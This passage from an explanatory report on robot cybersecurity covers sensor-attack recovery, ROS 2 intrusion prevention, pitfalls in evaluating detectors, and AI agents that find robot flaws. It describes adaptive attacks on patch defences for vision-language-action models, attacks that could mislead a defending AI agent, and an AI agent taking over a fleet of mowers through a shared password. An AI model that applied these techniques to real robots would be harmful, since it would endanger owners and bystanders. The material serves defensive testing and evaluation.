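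4. **Continue with the remaining sensors.** The robot combines the rebuilt values with live readings from the sensors it still trusts.

The inspection robot has an advantage in the third step, because it can also find its position by matching a LiDAR scan to its map.

A robot can recover better from an attack if it keeps using the sensors that were not affected. In one test, a drone received false GNSS and accelerometer data during take-off. A recovery method that ignored every sensor made it climb to 18 metres instead of 10, and after a second attack it landed 15 metres from its destination. In a similar test with DeLorean, which kept using the unaffected sensors, the drone strayed no more than 1.5 metres from its path during the first attack and landed where it should.

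The table shows the share of simulated missions that each method completed. An attack on one kind of sensor affected every sensor of that kind on the vehicle.

| Kinds of sensor attacked | Software estimates | PID-Piper | Ignore all sensors | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

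PID-Piper's collapse is not very surprising, since its designers had tested it only against attacks on the GNSS receiver and gyroscope and had excluded attacks on all sensors at once. When all five kinds of sensor are under attack, DeLorean has no reliable sensor left to use and does no better than the method that ignores them all.

Three real drones and a rover using DeLorean completed 92% to 94% of missions without a crash. DeLorean added 5.5% to 9.2% to the processing load and needed about half a megabyte of memory. Battery use during attacks rose by 14% to 22%, mainly because recovery made the motors work harder and for longer. DeLorean's separate diagnosis also filtered out some of the detector's mistakes. In 20 simulated flights with wind but no attack, it started one needless recovery, compared with three or four for other methods.

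These results are hard to transfer to the inspection robot. A mission counted as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination, but on an industrial site an error of that size could put the robot on the wrong side of a loading dock. The tests had no obstacles, and Dash and colleagues inserted the false data in software.

The saved history can also be corrupted. The team made its windows long enough to catch a slow attack within one, but an attack can start late in one window and continue into the next. In one test, a gradual attack began at 10 seconds and went undetected until 25. By then it had moved the drone 3.28 metres and corrupted the history that DeLorean relied on. The drone recovered, but an error that large could have taken the inspection robot off the dock.

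The right response also depends on which sensor is affected. The inspection robot can do without GNSS, as the Spot in the mine did. Losing its only IMU would be far more serious, because the robot needs it to balance. A second IMU of a different model would probably help more than trying to rebuild the missing data.

### Newer recovery methods

PID-Piper and DeLorean both act only after a detector raises an alarm. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that is meant to keep a drone flying safely during an attack without switching to a recovery mode. As in *PA-LOCO*, training uses a teacher and a student. The teacher network receives information about which sensor is under attack, how strong the attack is and how long it lasts. It summarises the drone's state in a short list of numbers, and the controller learns to fly from that summary. The student network learns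 to produce nearly the same summary from recent sensor readings alone, and replaces the teacher in flight.

Dash and colleagues report that the controller also works against types of attack it was not trained on, and that training it takes fewer resources than repeated adversarial training. They adapted the idea from work on four-legged robots whose sensors were not under attack, so it might transfer back to the inspection robot. It would still need to be tested against false tilt readings on a real robot.

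Another option is to limit where the robot can go while its sensors are in doubt. In tests reported in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a drone with two sets of sensors stayed out of unsafe regions even though one set was under attack.

The robot may also need somewhere safe to go. Recovery controllers usually rely on places that a planner chose before the mission, and these may no longer be safe when the alarm comes. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose using a model that understands images to choose the place instead. In their example, a drone must choose among four rooftops, two of them crowded with people. A second program would check that the chosen place is safe and reachable, because the model could make a mistake or an attacker could mislead it. They have not yet evaluated this part of the design. The inspection robot works on a known site, so its owner can simply mark its map with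 several flat areas away from walkways and ledges, and the robot can use its LiDAR to check that the nearest one is clear.

### Automatic blocking in ROS 2

Replacing a sensor does not help when an intruder controls one of the robot's programs. An ordinary intrusion prevention system blocks suspicious network traffic, but it cannot make a robot keep its arm still or stay out of a room. *Towards a Robotic Intrusion Prevention System* (Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes linking threat levels to operating modes. Robots already use these modes for safety, for example to move more slowly when people are near.

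Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz (2024), in *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2*, turned the idea into working software:

1. A monitor lists the robot's nodes and topics at regular intervals and can read selected messages.
2. An engine checks this information against the owner's rules, such as "only the planner may publish velocity commands".
3. If something breaks a rule, the engine can raise the alert level, sound an alarm or run another program, such as a firewall.
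4. Each alert level has a matching mode, which might switch off the camera, close part of the map or halt the robot.

The team tested RIPS on a TIAGo, a wheeled social robot, with more than 56 nodes and 213 topics. In one experiment, a program that was supposed to record video tried to send the robot into a forbidden area. RIPS changed the robot's mode after an average of 0.832 seconds over ten runs. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot would travel 1.25 metres in that time, before any braking.

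RIPS responds much more slowly when it reads more data. When it looked for malicious code in messages on one topic, it responded in 0.15 seconds. When it read nearly all topics, the average rose to 3.8 seconds in the slowest setting, although the median was only 1.1 seconds. According to the paper, the robot would travel less than three metres in the worst case, but at top speed it would cover 5.7 metres in 3.8 seconds. Monitoring one depth-camera topic slowed the whole robot. On the inspection robot, RIPS should monitor the velocity topic closely and ignore most camera data.

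RIPS also needs SROS2 in its strict setting, because the RIPS rules depend on identifying each node correctly. Messages have to go to all subscribers at once, or a hijacked program could send a command to the walking controller and hide it from the monitor. RIPS itself has to remain intact, so it is safer to run it on a separate computer.

An intruder can also use RIPS's rules against the robot. In another experiment, RIPS switched off the camera when a fifth program subscribed to the video. An intruder with a valid certificate could subscribe an extra program deliberately to stop inspections. By default, the alert level can only rise until a person lowers it, so a single false alarm could end the day's patrols. The owner can mark a level as "soft", which lets the robot step down one level by itself, but an intruder might then wait for it to do so.

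### When one robot in a fleet is compromised

An intruder may use one robot to reach others. If the site had several inspection robots and one of them started running an unknown program, the owner could:

1. **Make it safe before cutting it off.** Cutting the Wi-Fi first could trigger a software stop like Spot's and make the robot drop. It should sit down away from people.
2. **Block it from outside.** The site's firewall should do this, because the intruder may control any firewall on the robot. This does not stop a Bluetooth attack like the one on Unitree's G1, so staff should also move the robot out of range of the others or, after saving its logs, switch it off.
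3. **Cancel its credentials.** This includes its cloud login, any key it shares with other robots, and its SROS2 certificates, which can be slow to cancel.
4. **Reject its data.** The other robots should stop using maps and positions it has shared since it was last known to be sound.
5. **Search the rest of the fleet** for the same program, the same network destinations and the same changes to files.

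If several robots show the same signs at the same time, the intruder may have come through the manufacturer's cloud service or a software update. Isolating one robot would then achieve little, and the owner should disconnect the whole fleet from that service, even though this stops remote reports. These steps are inferred from how known attacks spread and have not been proven on a working fleet.

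False satellite signals can affect a whole group even when every robot's software is sound. If a spoofer shifts all the reported positions by the same amount, the distances between the robots still look right, so comparing them doesn't reveal the attack. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) addresses this by giving some drones an independent position fix, for example from camera images. The others use radio to measure their distance from neighbours and calculate their own positions. In mostly simulated tests, their error stayed within half a metre under realistic radio noise. The group could correct for 25% of participants being compromised, with an error of 0.31 metres, but not for 50%, when the error reached 2.27 metres.

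### What the operator needs to see

Driving a legged robot takes more concentration than driving a wheeled one, according to Sabouri, because the operator has to judge terrain, gait and balance at the same time. An alarm should therefore be short enough to understand at a glance. For a GNSS attack, the tablet might display: "Robot 2 is ignoring GNSS. Position differs from LiDAR by 0.8 m. Speed cut to 0.25 m/s. Dock edge 4 m ahead." Below this message, the tablet should have buttons to stop the robot, send it to a safe area or let it continue, and a link to the full evidence for a security specialist. If the camera or its network connection may be compromised, the tablet should mark the video as unreliable.

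In the TIAGo experiments, RIPS made the robot announce "too many subscribers for the camera" and play a siren. The announcement would help an engineer, but a visitor standing beside the robot would not know whether to move away. A spoken warning should tell people nearby what to do.

People tend to respond more slowly to alarms that are usually false, or to ignore them. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. There is little evidence about robot operators, but they have the same reason to stop paying attention. If a detector raises one false alarm a day and the site suffers one attack a year, an operator who dismisses every alarm will be right more than 99% of the time.

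The robot can handle weak alarms itself with responses that are easy to reverse, such as slowing down or ignoring GNSS for a minute, and list those alarms in a daily summary for the operator. It should interrupt the operator only when a person has to make a decision. An attacker could still set off false alarms for weeks until somebody switches the detector off. A sudden rise in false alarms should therefore be investigated, and no single operator should be able to disable the detector.

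## Testing whether a detector or defence will hold in use

An intrusion detector for the inspection robot might be described as "99% accurate", meaning that 99% of all its decisions were correct. In the earlier example, a two-hour patrol had 7,200 windows, of which 100 were attack windows. The detector caught 90 of the attack windows and raised 71 false alarms, which gives an accuracy of 98.9%. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 98.6%, because it would be right about all 7,100 normal windows. On ROSPaCe, a detector that always raised an alarm would score 78%.

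### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient

Balanced accuracy gives attacks and normal data equal weight, however rare the attacks are:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

The example detector scores (90% + 99%) / 2 = 94.5%. A detector that never raises an alarm, flags everything, or guesses scores 50%.

A detector can have high balanced accuracy even if most of its alarms are false. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) drops in that case, because it uses all four counts:

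MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms, FN the number of missed attacks, and TN the number of normal windows that the detector ignored. A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses has an MCC of about 0. The example detector's MCC is 0.70. If the patrol had ten times as many normal windows and the same false positive rate, balanced accuracy would stay at 94.5%, but the MCC would fall to 0.32.

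Many papers report the F1 score instead, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It leaves out true negatives, so it can be very high when attacks make up most of the test data.

### Faults in the test data

Test scores can be misleadingly high when the training and test sets contain data from the same recordings. Windows recorded a second apart on the same patrol are nearly identical, so if an engineer shuffles all the windows before splitting them, a model can score well by recognising the patrol. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured this effect on radio recordings of two drone models, with four recordings of each cut into short segments. With shuffled segments, a classifier told the drone models apart with an F1 score of 0.74. When Shulman held out whole recordings for testing, the score fell to 0.46, about the level of guessing.

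Shulman also built artificial data in which no model could exceed about 65% accuracy on new recordings. Each recording had its own background, like the Wi-Fi noise of a particular place. As the background grew stronger, accuracy on shuffled data rose to 100%, while accuracy on new recordings fell to about 50%. Mathematically, even a simple linear model can memorise which label belongs to which recording if there are no more recordings than background features. An owner with ten recorded patrols and 80 features per window easily meets this condition.

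The effect is sometimes smaller. *EchoHawk* (2026), which detects drones by their sound, reports that one model's recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 93.7% to 87.5% once all clips from the same session and source were kept in the same split. *A2A-UAV* (2026) avoids the problem by assigning each group of drone recordings as a whole to training (68 groups), tuning (15) or testing (26). *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) also recommends removing duplicates before splitting the data, and using only the training set when scaling or selecting features.

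A detector can learn to identify attacks from their timestamps, just as it could from the attacker's address in ROSPaCe. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) examined 3.6 million traffic records from a network of small connected devices. In six of the seven attack categories, one computer had sent 99.5% of the attack traffic, and the engineers had recorded each category in its own period. Using only traffic behaviour, a tree model caught 36% of the records from ARP spoofing, in which an attacker diverts other devices' traffic through their own computer. With timestamps added, it caught 99.5%, because it had learned when the attacks took place. If the inspection robot's owner stages every attack on a Tuesday afternoon, the detector may learn to flag data by when it was recorded instead of by signs of an attack.

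Safety precautions can cause a similar fault. The Car-Hacking dataset, a popular collection of a car's internal network traffic, contains attacks recorded while the car stood still and normal traffic recorded while it was moving. A detector trained on it may therefore learn to recognise a parked car rather than an attack. The inspection robot's owner might likewise attack it only on its charging dock, so that it cannot fall on anyone, and record normal data only on patrol. The detector could then raise an alarm every time the robot charges and miss an attack while it walks. The owner should also record normal data at the dock and stage some attacks while the robot walks on a safety rope.

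Another common mistake is choosing the alarm threshold using the test data. Suppose an engineer tries 100 thresholds on the test patrols and reports the best. That threshold may be just above the residuals that dry gravel caused on those days, and wet gravel may set off false alarms the following week. The engineer should set the threshold on one group of patrols and test it on another.

Scores per message and scores per window are not comparable. Suppose a network carries 1,600 normal messages a second, a detector has an independent 1 in 1,600 chance of wrongly flagging each one, and a single flagged message is enough to flag a one-second window. The false positive rate is about 0.06% per message but about 63% per window. Recall can also differ. If an attacker sends ten forged velocity commands a second and the detector catches one of them, recall is 10% per message and 100% per window.

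### Five detectors on seven datasets

In June 2026, Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, tested how far published results for car intrusion detectors hold on other data. A car's control units exchange short messages over a network called the CAN bus, which has no built-in security. Each message has an identifier and up to eight bytes of data. The team rebuilt five published detectors:

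- FlowNGram learns which sequences of message identifiers are normal.
- MBA-OCSVM is a one-class model that uses message identifiers, frequencies and other statistics.
- AssocRules learns which states of the car normally occur together.
- CANShield and CANet are neural networks that rebuild the signals inside the messages, such as speed, and flag large errors.

The team retrained every detector on normal traffic from each dataset but kept its design and mostly its default settings. The results therefore show how well each design works on a new car after retraining. Using a trained model on another car without retraining would be a harder test.

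The table covers the three detectors that the team tested on injected messages. Each cell gives balanced accuracy, then the MCC, both as percentages.

| Dataset | FlowNGram | MBA-OCSVM | AssocRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGA (Volvo V40) | 99.81 / 99.58 | 56.59 / 10.05 | 67.60 / 56.24 |
| Car-Hacking (Hyundai Sonata) | 82.75 / 46.94 | 98.26 / 96.28 | 98.82 / 97.90 |
| OTIDS (Kia Soul) | 50.00 / 0.00 | 89.04 / 77.59 | 50.00 / 0.00 |
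| CIDv2 (Opel Astra) | 80.02 / 19.18 | 82.78 / 80.80 | 50.01 / 0.24 |
| CIDv2 (Renault Clio) | 70.97 / 22.02 | 87.17 / 85.34 | 90.00 / 88.43 |
| CIDv2 (laboratory network) | 66.36 / 26.30 | 85.01 / 80.64 | 72.69 / 45.27 |
| CrySyS (car on public roads) | 98.31 / 89.08 | 95.38 / 94.43 | 97.30 / 96.69 |
| ROAD (car on rollers) | 55.60 / 11.61 | 96.49 / 93.28 | 57.75 / 26.96 |

FlowNGram was almost perfect on DAGA, the dataset from its own paper, but no better than guessing on OTIDS. MBA-OCSVM scored 98.26% on Car-Hacking, which its designers had used, but 56.59% on DAGA. Any of the three detectors could look best to a buyer who saw only one row of this table.

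MBA-OCSVM had a high F1 score on DAGA, 97.82%. But if all three scores come from the same counts, about 98% of the test data came from attacks, and the detector wrongly flagged more than 80% of the normal data.

The CIDv2 results are the most useful for a robot owner, because that dataset contains identical attacks on two cars. AssocRules worked well on the Renault and failed on the Opel, so the difference probably comes from the cars' normal traffic. A detector that works on one model of robot could similarly fail on another, even after retraining.

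The two neural networks, which the team tested on altered signals, did well on artificial data and much worse on data from real cars:

| Dataset | CANet | CANShield |
|---|---|---|
| SynCAN (artificial) | 90.95 / 85.92 | 91.46 / 83.68 |
| ROAD | 69.65 / 17.18 | 76.24 / 50.15 |
| CrySyS | 66.04 / 26.96 | 58.83 / 11.78 |

Changing the settings improved results on the real data only slightly. The artificial dataset has a few signals that all behave alike, whereas a real car has many that behave differently from one another.

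Results also varied by type of attack. MBA-OCSVM's F1 score was 94.2% for message floods but 2.7% for replayed messages. None of the first three detectors scored above 13.5% when an attacker silenced a control unit instead of adding messages.

Koltai and colleagues did not tune the detectors much, so the original designers might get better results. But for detectors that output a score, the team used the threshold with the best F1 score. The training data contained no attacks, so this threshold presumably came from the test data, and an owner would probably get worse results. The table also mixes scores per message and per window, because the team reported whichever suited each detector. These choices affect individual figures but are unlikely to explain a fall from 99.81% to 50%.

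#### A results table with swapped counts

The team had planned to include a sixth detector, SAIDuCANT, which Olufowobi and colleagues published in 2020. While rebuilding it, they noticed that the figures for correct alarms and correctly ignored normal data seemed to be swapped in the paper's results table. The recalculated scores were very different from the published ones. Olufowobi and colleagues confirmed the inconsistency, but by then many other researchers had cited the paper.

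The same swap would raise the precision of the inspection robot's example detector from 56% to 99% and its recall from 90% to 99.9%. A reader can catch this error by adding the correct alarms to the missed attacks, because the total should equal the number of attacks in the test. Here the total would be 7,039 instead of 100.

### Attackers who know the defence

Even a fair test on good data usually repeats attacks that somebody designed before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker studies the defence first. Against a robot that checks its camera images for patches, this attacker would search for a patch that solves:

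maximise: (error of the robot's model) − λ × (alarm score of the defence)

The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. Testers try several values, because raising λ makes the patch harder for the defence to detect but may also make it less harmful.

Work on image classifiers showed researchers why such tests are needed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. For example, if a model rounds the brightness of each pixel, a tiny change has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker's search stops. But the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding were not there and continue the search, so the model is no harder to fool.

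By 2020, many researchers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences whose designers had tried such tests. No single method worked against all thirteen, so the team concluded that testers have to design an attack for each defence. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no current defence combines a guarantee, practical robustness and the ability to work with large models.

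#### Recent tests on robots and their cameras

The same warning applies to defences that hide patches from a camera model. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 of them and found that adaptive attacks could get past many. One defence, PAD, held up well, which the team attributes to a complex component that makes gradients hard to use. The 2018 findings are a reason to treat this result with caution, since a better attack might get past PAD too. The defence that located patches most accurately was not the one that best protected the detector, so owners should ask how often the robot still detects the person.

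The camera-and-joint check by Wang, Li and Xu has some of the better evidence among defences for vision-language-action models, because they tried to defeat it themselves, though only in simulation. Its 80% success rate on a real robot arm comes from 20 runs against an existing attack, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%.

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write programs to attack and defend a simulated car and a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. After each of eight rounds, both sides could adapt by reading the opposing programs and rewriting their own.

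In the third round, the car's defender added a program that sent its own driving commands when other messages looked false, and the car reached its goal in all five tests. However, the program stopped sending commands whenever it detected another program publishing to the same topic. In the fourth round, an attacker published to that topic on purpose and the car crashed, exposing a weakness that the third-round tests had missed.

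The humanoid always completed its three-metre walk when nobody attacked. When it had no defence, 30 of the 40 attacks stopped it, and adding a defence let it complete only 11 of 90 walks against those 30 attacks. In one round, the defender lowered the largest tilt reading it would accept from about 20° to 13°, and the robot then completed two of three walks against false IMU data. A later attacker kept its false rotation readings below the defender's limit, much as the hidden sensor attacks on drones did. Benaharon's team ran each contest only once, used simple tasks, and gave the attackers access to the robot's messages from the start.

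For in-vehicle intrusion detectors, Koltai and colleagues describe testing against adaptive attackers as an open problem that has received little attention.

A detector that resists altered versions of known attacks may still miss new ones. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested four network detectors that were nearly perfect on known attacks and mostly withstood small changes to those attacks. The detectors missed 24% to 77% of the traffic from kinds of attack absent from their training data. Two anomaly detectors trained only on normal traffic did not solve the problem when limited to a 1% alert rate.

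### Simulation, bench tests and field trials

| Setting | What it does well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of runs, including falls and collisions | Computing delays, real sensor noise, slipping feet, printed colours |
| Bench hardware, such as a robot on a stand | Real computers, sensors and network | Rough ground, weather, radio reflections, passers-by |
| Field trial | The actual site and its normal traffic | Rare events, and attacks too dangerous or illegal to stage |

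A defence that works in simulation may be too slow for a real robot, because a simulator can pause while the model decides what to do and a real robot keeps moving. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that tries several ways of covering a suspected patch and keeps the one that best restores the model's attention. Against one attack, it raised OpenVLA's success rate in simulation from zero to 53%. Decisions took an average of 0.55 seconds, but the full check, which runs every 20 steps, took 5.9 seconds. At 1.3 m/s, the inspection robot would walk more than seven metres in that time. The tests covered four kinds of ready-made patch but no attacker who adapts to the defence, so the 53% may also be too high.

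The ranking of defences can change when they are tested with real cameras. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels, PAD did worse than many defences it had beaten on digital images. It often mistook people for patches and erased them from the image, which could cause a robot to have the kind of collision the defence was meant to prevent. The defences were weakest when the patch faced the camera almost directly, as it would when the inspection robot stops in front of a gauge.

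Bench tests also miss some of the conditions a robot meets in use. The ROAD team put its car on rollers for safety, so the data lack the variety of real roads. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) reviewed 89 public datasets in *Network Intrusion Datasets* and warned that test networks tend to be simpler than real ones. They cite research showing that many flooding attacks in such datasets would not have disrupted a realistic target. A robot on a stand also does not produce the bursts of traffic that Sabouri expects when a walking robot moves from one kind of ground to another.

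A field trial is the best way to measure false alarms, but it takes a long time. If a detector runs for 30 days without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten days. The trial also provides little information about recall unless somebody attacks the robot during it. The owner can stage harmless attacks, such as a forged command to walk slowly across an empty yard, and test dangerous ones in simulation and on the bench.

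### Evidence to ask for

Before trusting a detector or defence, the robot's owner should ask for:

- the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed attacks and correctly ignored data, for each kind of attack;
- the number of false alarms a day on patrols that nobody used for training or for setting the threshold;
- confirmation that training and test data came from separate recordings, and that the model did not use addresses or timestamps;
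- results on another robot or site, and on a kind of attack that was missing from the training data;
- the share of whole attacks caught and the delay before the first alarm, both at the threshold the robot will use;
- the results of an attack designed against this particular defence, preferably by an independent team;
- the robot's success rate and reaction time with the defence running and no attack, measured on its own computer;
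- the number of runs on real hardware, including the failures.

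## Finding and fixing flaws with AI agents, and the legal duties

Detectors and hardened models do not fix programming errors. Somebody still has to find each error, and the maker has to repair it, preferably before selling the robot. AI agents, which are language models that run software tools and act on the results, can now do much of the searching, but attackers can use them too.

### How an agent searches a robot

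Suppose the inspection robot's maker gives an agent a finished robot a month before release. The search would go roughly as follows:

1. **Map the interfaces.** The agent lists the robot's radios, sockets, network services, ROS 2 topics and cloud connections.
2. **Read the software.** It examines the robot's firmware (its built-in software) and the tablet app for stored passwords, undocumented commands and unsigned updates.
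3. **Propose weaknesses.** If the app contains a password, for example, the agent might suggest that the same password opens every robot of that model.
4. **Test them.** It tries each idea on a robot that hangs from a stand on an isolated network, and drops the ideas that fail.
5. **Report.** It records what it did, what happened and how to repair the flaw. An engineer repeats the test before anyone changes the software.

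A language model can lose track of its earlier findings during a long search. *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Somma, Großpointner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work among three agents to prevent this. A planner writes a list of tasks, an executor carries them out, and a memory agent adds the results to a map of the network. The planner consults this map before writing its next list. A person decides when the agents may move from scanning to attacking, and can use the map to trace how they reached each finding.

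The system succeeded in all five test runs, but the target was a small simulated factory network, and the last task was only to read a message on an unprotected ROS topic. Five runs are also too few to establish reliability, because a system that works 55% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all five.

An agent may show that a robot accepts a forged command without showing whether the robot would then fall over. Simulation can help determine that. In August 2026 VicOne released a free add-on for NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator that lets developers test attacks, such as manipulated images and hijacked commands, on a model of their own robot. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) relies on the company's description and gives no measure of how well the simulated results match real robots.

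### Thirty-eight flaws in three consumer robots

The best-known test of such an agent on real robots dates from March 2026. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used CAI, an agent made by Alias Robotics, where most of them work; one co-author came from IOActive. They gave CAI each product's name and access to the robot, but no manuals or earlier research. Human operators guided the work and stepped in for safety when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud service.

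| Robot | Flaws | Example of what an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Send commands to other owners' mowers |
| Hypershell X powered exoskeleton | 12 | Connect by Bluetooth without a login and reach the motor commands |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Turn off the suction motors while the robot is on a window |

IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) rates 16 of the 38 flaws critical, 14 high, six medium and two low. Three have weaker evidence than the rest. The team found two of the exoskeleton flaws by reading code and did not confirm them with a working attack, and it saw one problem with the window cleaner's cloud service only once.

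One robot can expose a whole fleet, as the lawnmower result shows. CAI took full control of the mower through a maintenance connection that required no login. The mower stored the same password as every other Hookii mower, and CAI used it to reach the maker's message server, which still had its factory-set administrator login. There CAI listed 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could send commands to them. It also found that the mower reported its location every 30 seconds without encryption and gave its owner no way to refuse.

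#### Has AI removed the need for expertise?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that anyone with such a tool can now find flaws that used to take months of specialist research. CAI needed about seven hours in total for the three robots. The team estimates that experts would have needed 33 hours, but neither number comes from a controlled measurement.

In the study's one comparison with human testers, an independent team assessed the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. CAI was probably faster, since its longest assessment seems to have taken about three hours, but five hours of human work is still far less than months.

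The study did not test whether beginners could do the same. Laflamme and Peng, who found the Go2's messaging flaw, co-wrote it with others, including an IOActive researcher who was already hacking robots in 2017. A fair test would compare people with no security training who use the agent with experts who work with and without it, all on the same robots.

Earlier results from the same company were weaker. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), an Alias Robotics agent solved six of 27 industrial and mobile robot challenges (22%), mostly the simpler ones. AI models have improved greatly since then, so a current agent would probably do better.

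Many of the flaws in the March study were also simple, such as missing logins, shared passwords and unsigned updates. IOActive's researchers found the same kinds of flaws in 2017 without AI. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that AI makes basic flaws in robots quick and cheap to find. That is still a serious problem for owners, because basic flaws are common and can be enough to let an attacker take over a fleet.

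#### How the manufacturers responded

The team tried to contact all three makers before publishing. Hypershell replied that it "is not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". IOActive's account quotes no reply from the other two. After IOActive's 2017 research, four of six makers replied, but two of them promised fixes that never came, and another flaw took more than a year to patch.

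The researchers decided not to request CVE numbers for the 38 flaws, arguing that the CVE system does little to get products repaired. Their frustration is understandable, but without CVE numbers, owners' scanners will miss these flaws.

### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

AI has greatly increased the number of known flaws in software of all kinds. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the count for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

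The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown more slowly than the number disclosed. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google figures showing that monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August, to 10,740. The number of exploited flaws rose 71%, from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. In July, the security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just 1% of the flaws discovered by AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). These counts include only attacks that somebody noticed.

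On 3 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation of flaws grow in line with their discovery (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, more cheaply and more persistently (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

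Attackers also use AI to develop attacks on flaws that nobody has patched. In May, Google described the first such attack that it believed criminals had built with AI, and said it might have stopped the criminals before they used the attack widely. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reported that Google's chief threat analyst thought there were probably many more.

A maker has some advantages over these attackers because it has the source code, can search for flaws before anyone else owns the robot, and can repeat the search after every change. But finding a flaw doesn't protect owners until the maker fixes it and they install the update. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculates that exploitation now begins on average seven days before a patch exists (Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*). That average covers only the small minority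 of flaws that attackers exploit, but for those, even an owner who installs every patch immediately may be too late.

Hurried patches can also do damage. Hendrix and Faler link outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator to the rush to repair flaws. They also note that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches has peaked. Patches for robot software may be further from their peak, since fewer people have searched that software for flaws.

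On 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which no flaw had been deliberately planted. Patching within hours is hard for a walking robot, because an update that changes the timing of its balance software needs testing on gravel and stairs. About half of known robot flaws have no confirmed fix. The inspection robot's owner will therefore gain more from reducing the robot's exposure, by keeping it on its own section of the network.

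Whether AI does more for attackers or defenders depends largely on the robot's maker. It helps owners if the maker searches for flaws and repairs them, but mainly helps attackers if the maker ignores reports of flaws.

### AI agents that defend a robot

Alias Robotics proposes that defenders use an AI agent too. The agent would learn the robot's normal behaviour, watch for intruders and make repairs while the robot is in use, for example by changing a shared password or closing a forgotten maintenance connection. Agents on different robots would also exchange warnings.

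Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, reports a test in which an attacking agent tried to reach a set of goals on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii lawnmower, first without protection and then with the company's Robot Immune System. Without protection, the agent reached 79% of its goals on the humanoid and 75% on the mower. With the product running, it reached only 14% and 8%, respectively. The agent never gained full control of either protected robot.

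These results are weak evidence for AI defenders, for several reasons:

- Alias Robotics sells the product and ran the tests, and the paper does not give the number of runs.
- The protected robots also had a firewall and other conventional defences. The test did not try those alone, so the AI agent's contribution is unknown. A simple firewall rule could have closed the mower's maintenance connection.
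- The paper does not describe a test against an adaptive attacker.
- It gives detection times of under 8 seconds for the humanoid and under 12 for the mower, but calls the timings "illustrative". At 1.3 m/s, the inspection robot would walk about 10 metres in 8 seconds and 16 metres in 12.

The paper also contains inconsistencies. It attributes all 38 flaws from the March study to the lawnmower, which had only nine of them. The text says the protected machines kept operating, but a table says the mower halted safely.

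In 23 contests between AI agents outside robotics, defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attackers broke in 28.3% of the time. The difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep their systems running and stop every intrusion. A robot's defender has to meet that stricter standard, because closing the wrong connection could cut off the walking controller.

A defending agent also gives attackers a new target. It needs permission to change passwords and block programs, so an intruder who misled it could lock out the operator. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges this risk and assumes that people will supervise the agent. For now, the inspection robot's owner could let an agent investigate alarms and suggest repairs, and use fixed rules to determine what it may do by itself. The agent should never change the balance software while the robot is walking.

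### The maker's work after release

The maker's work on security continues for as long as people use the robot:

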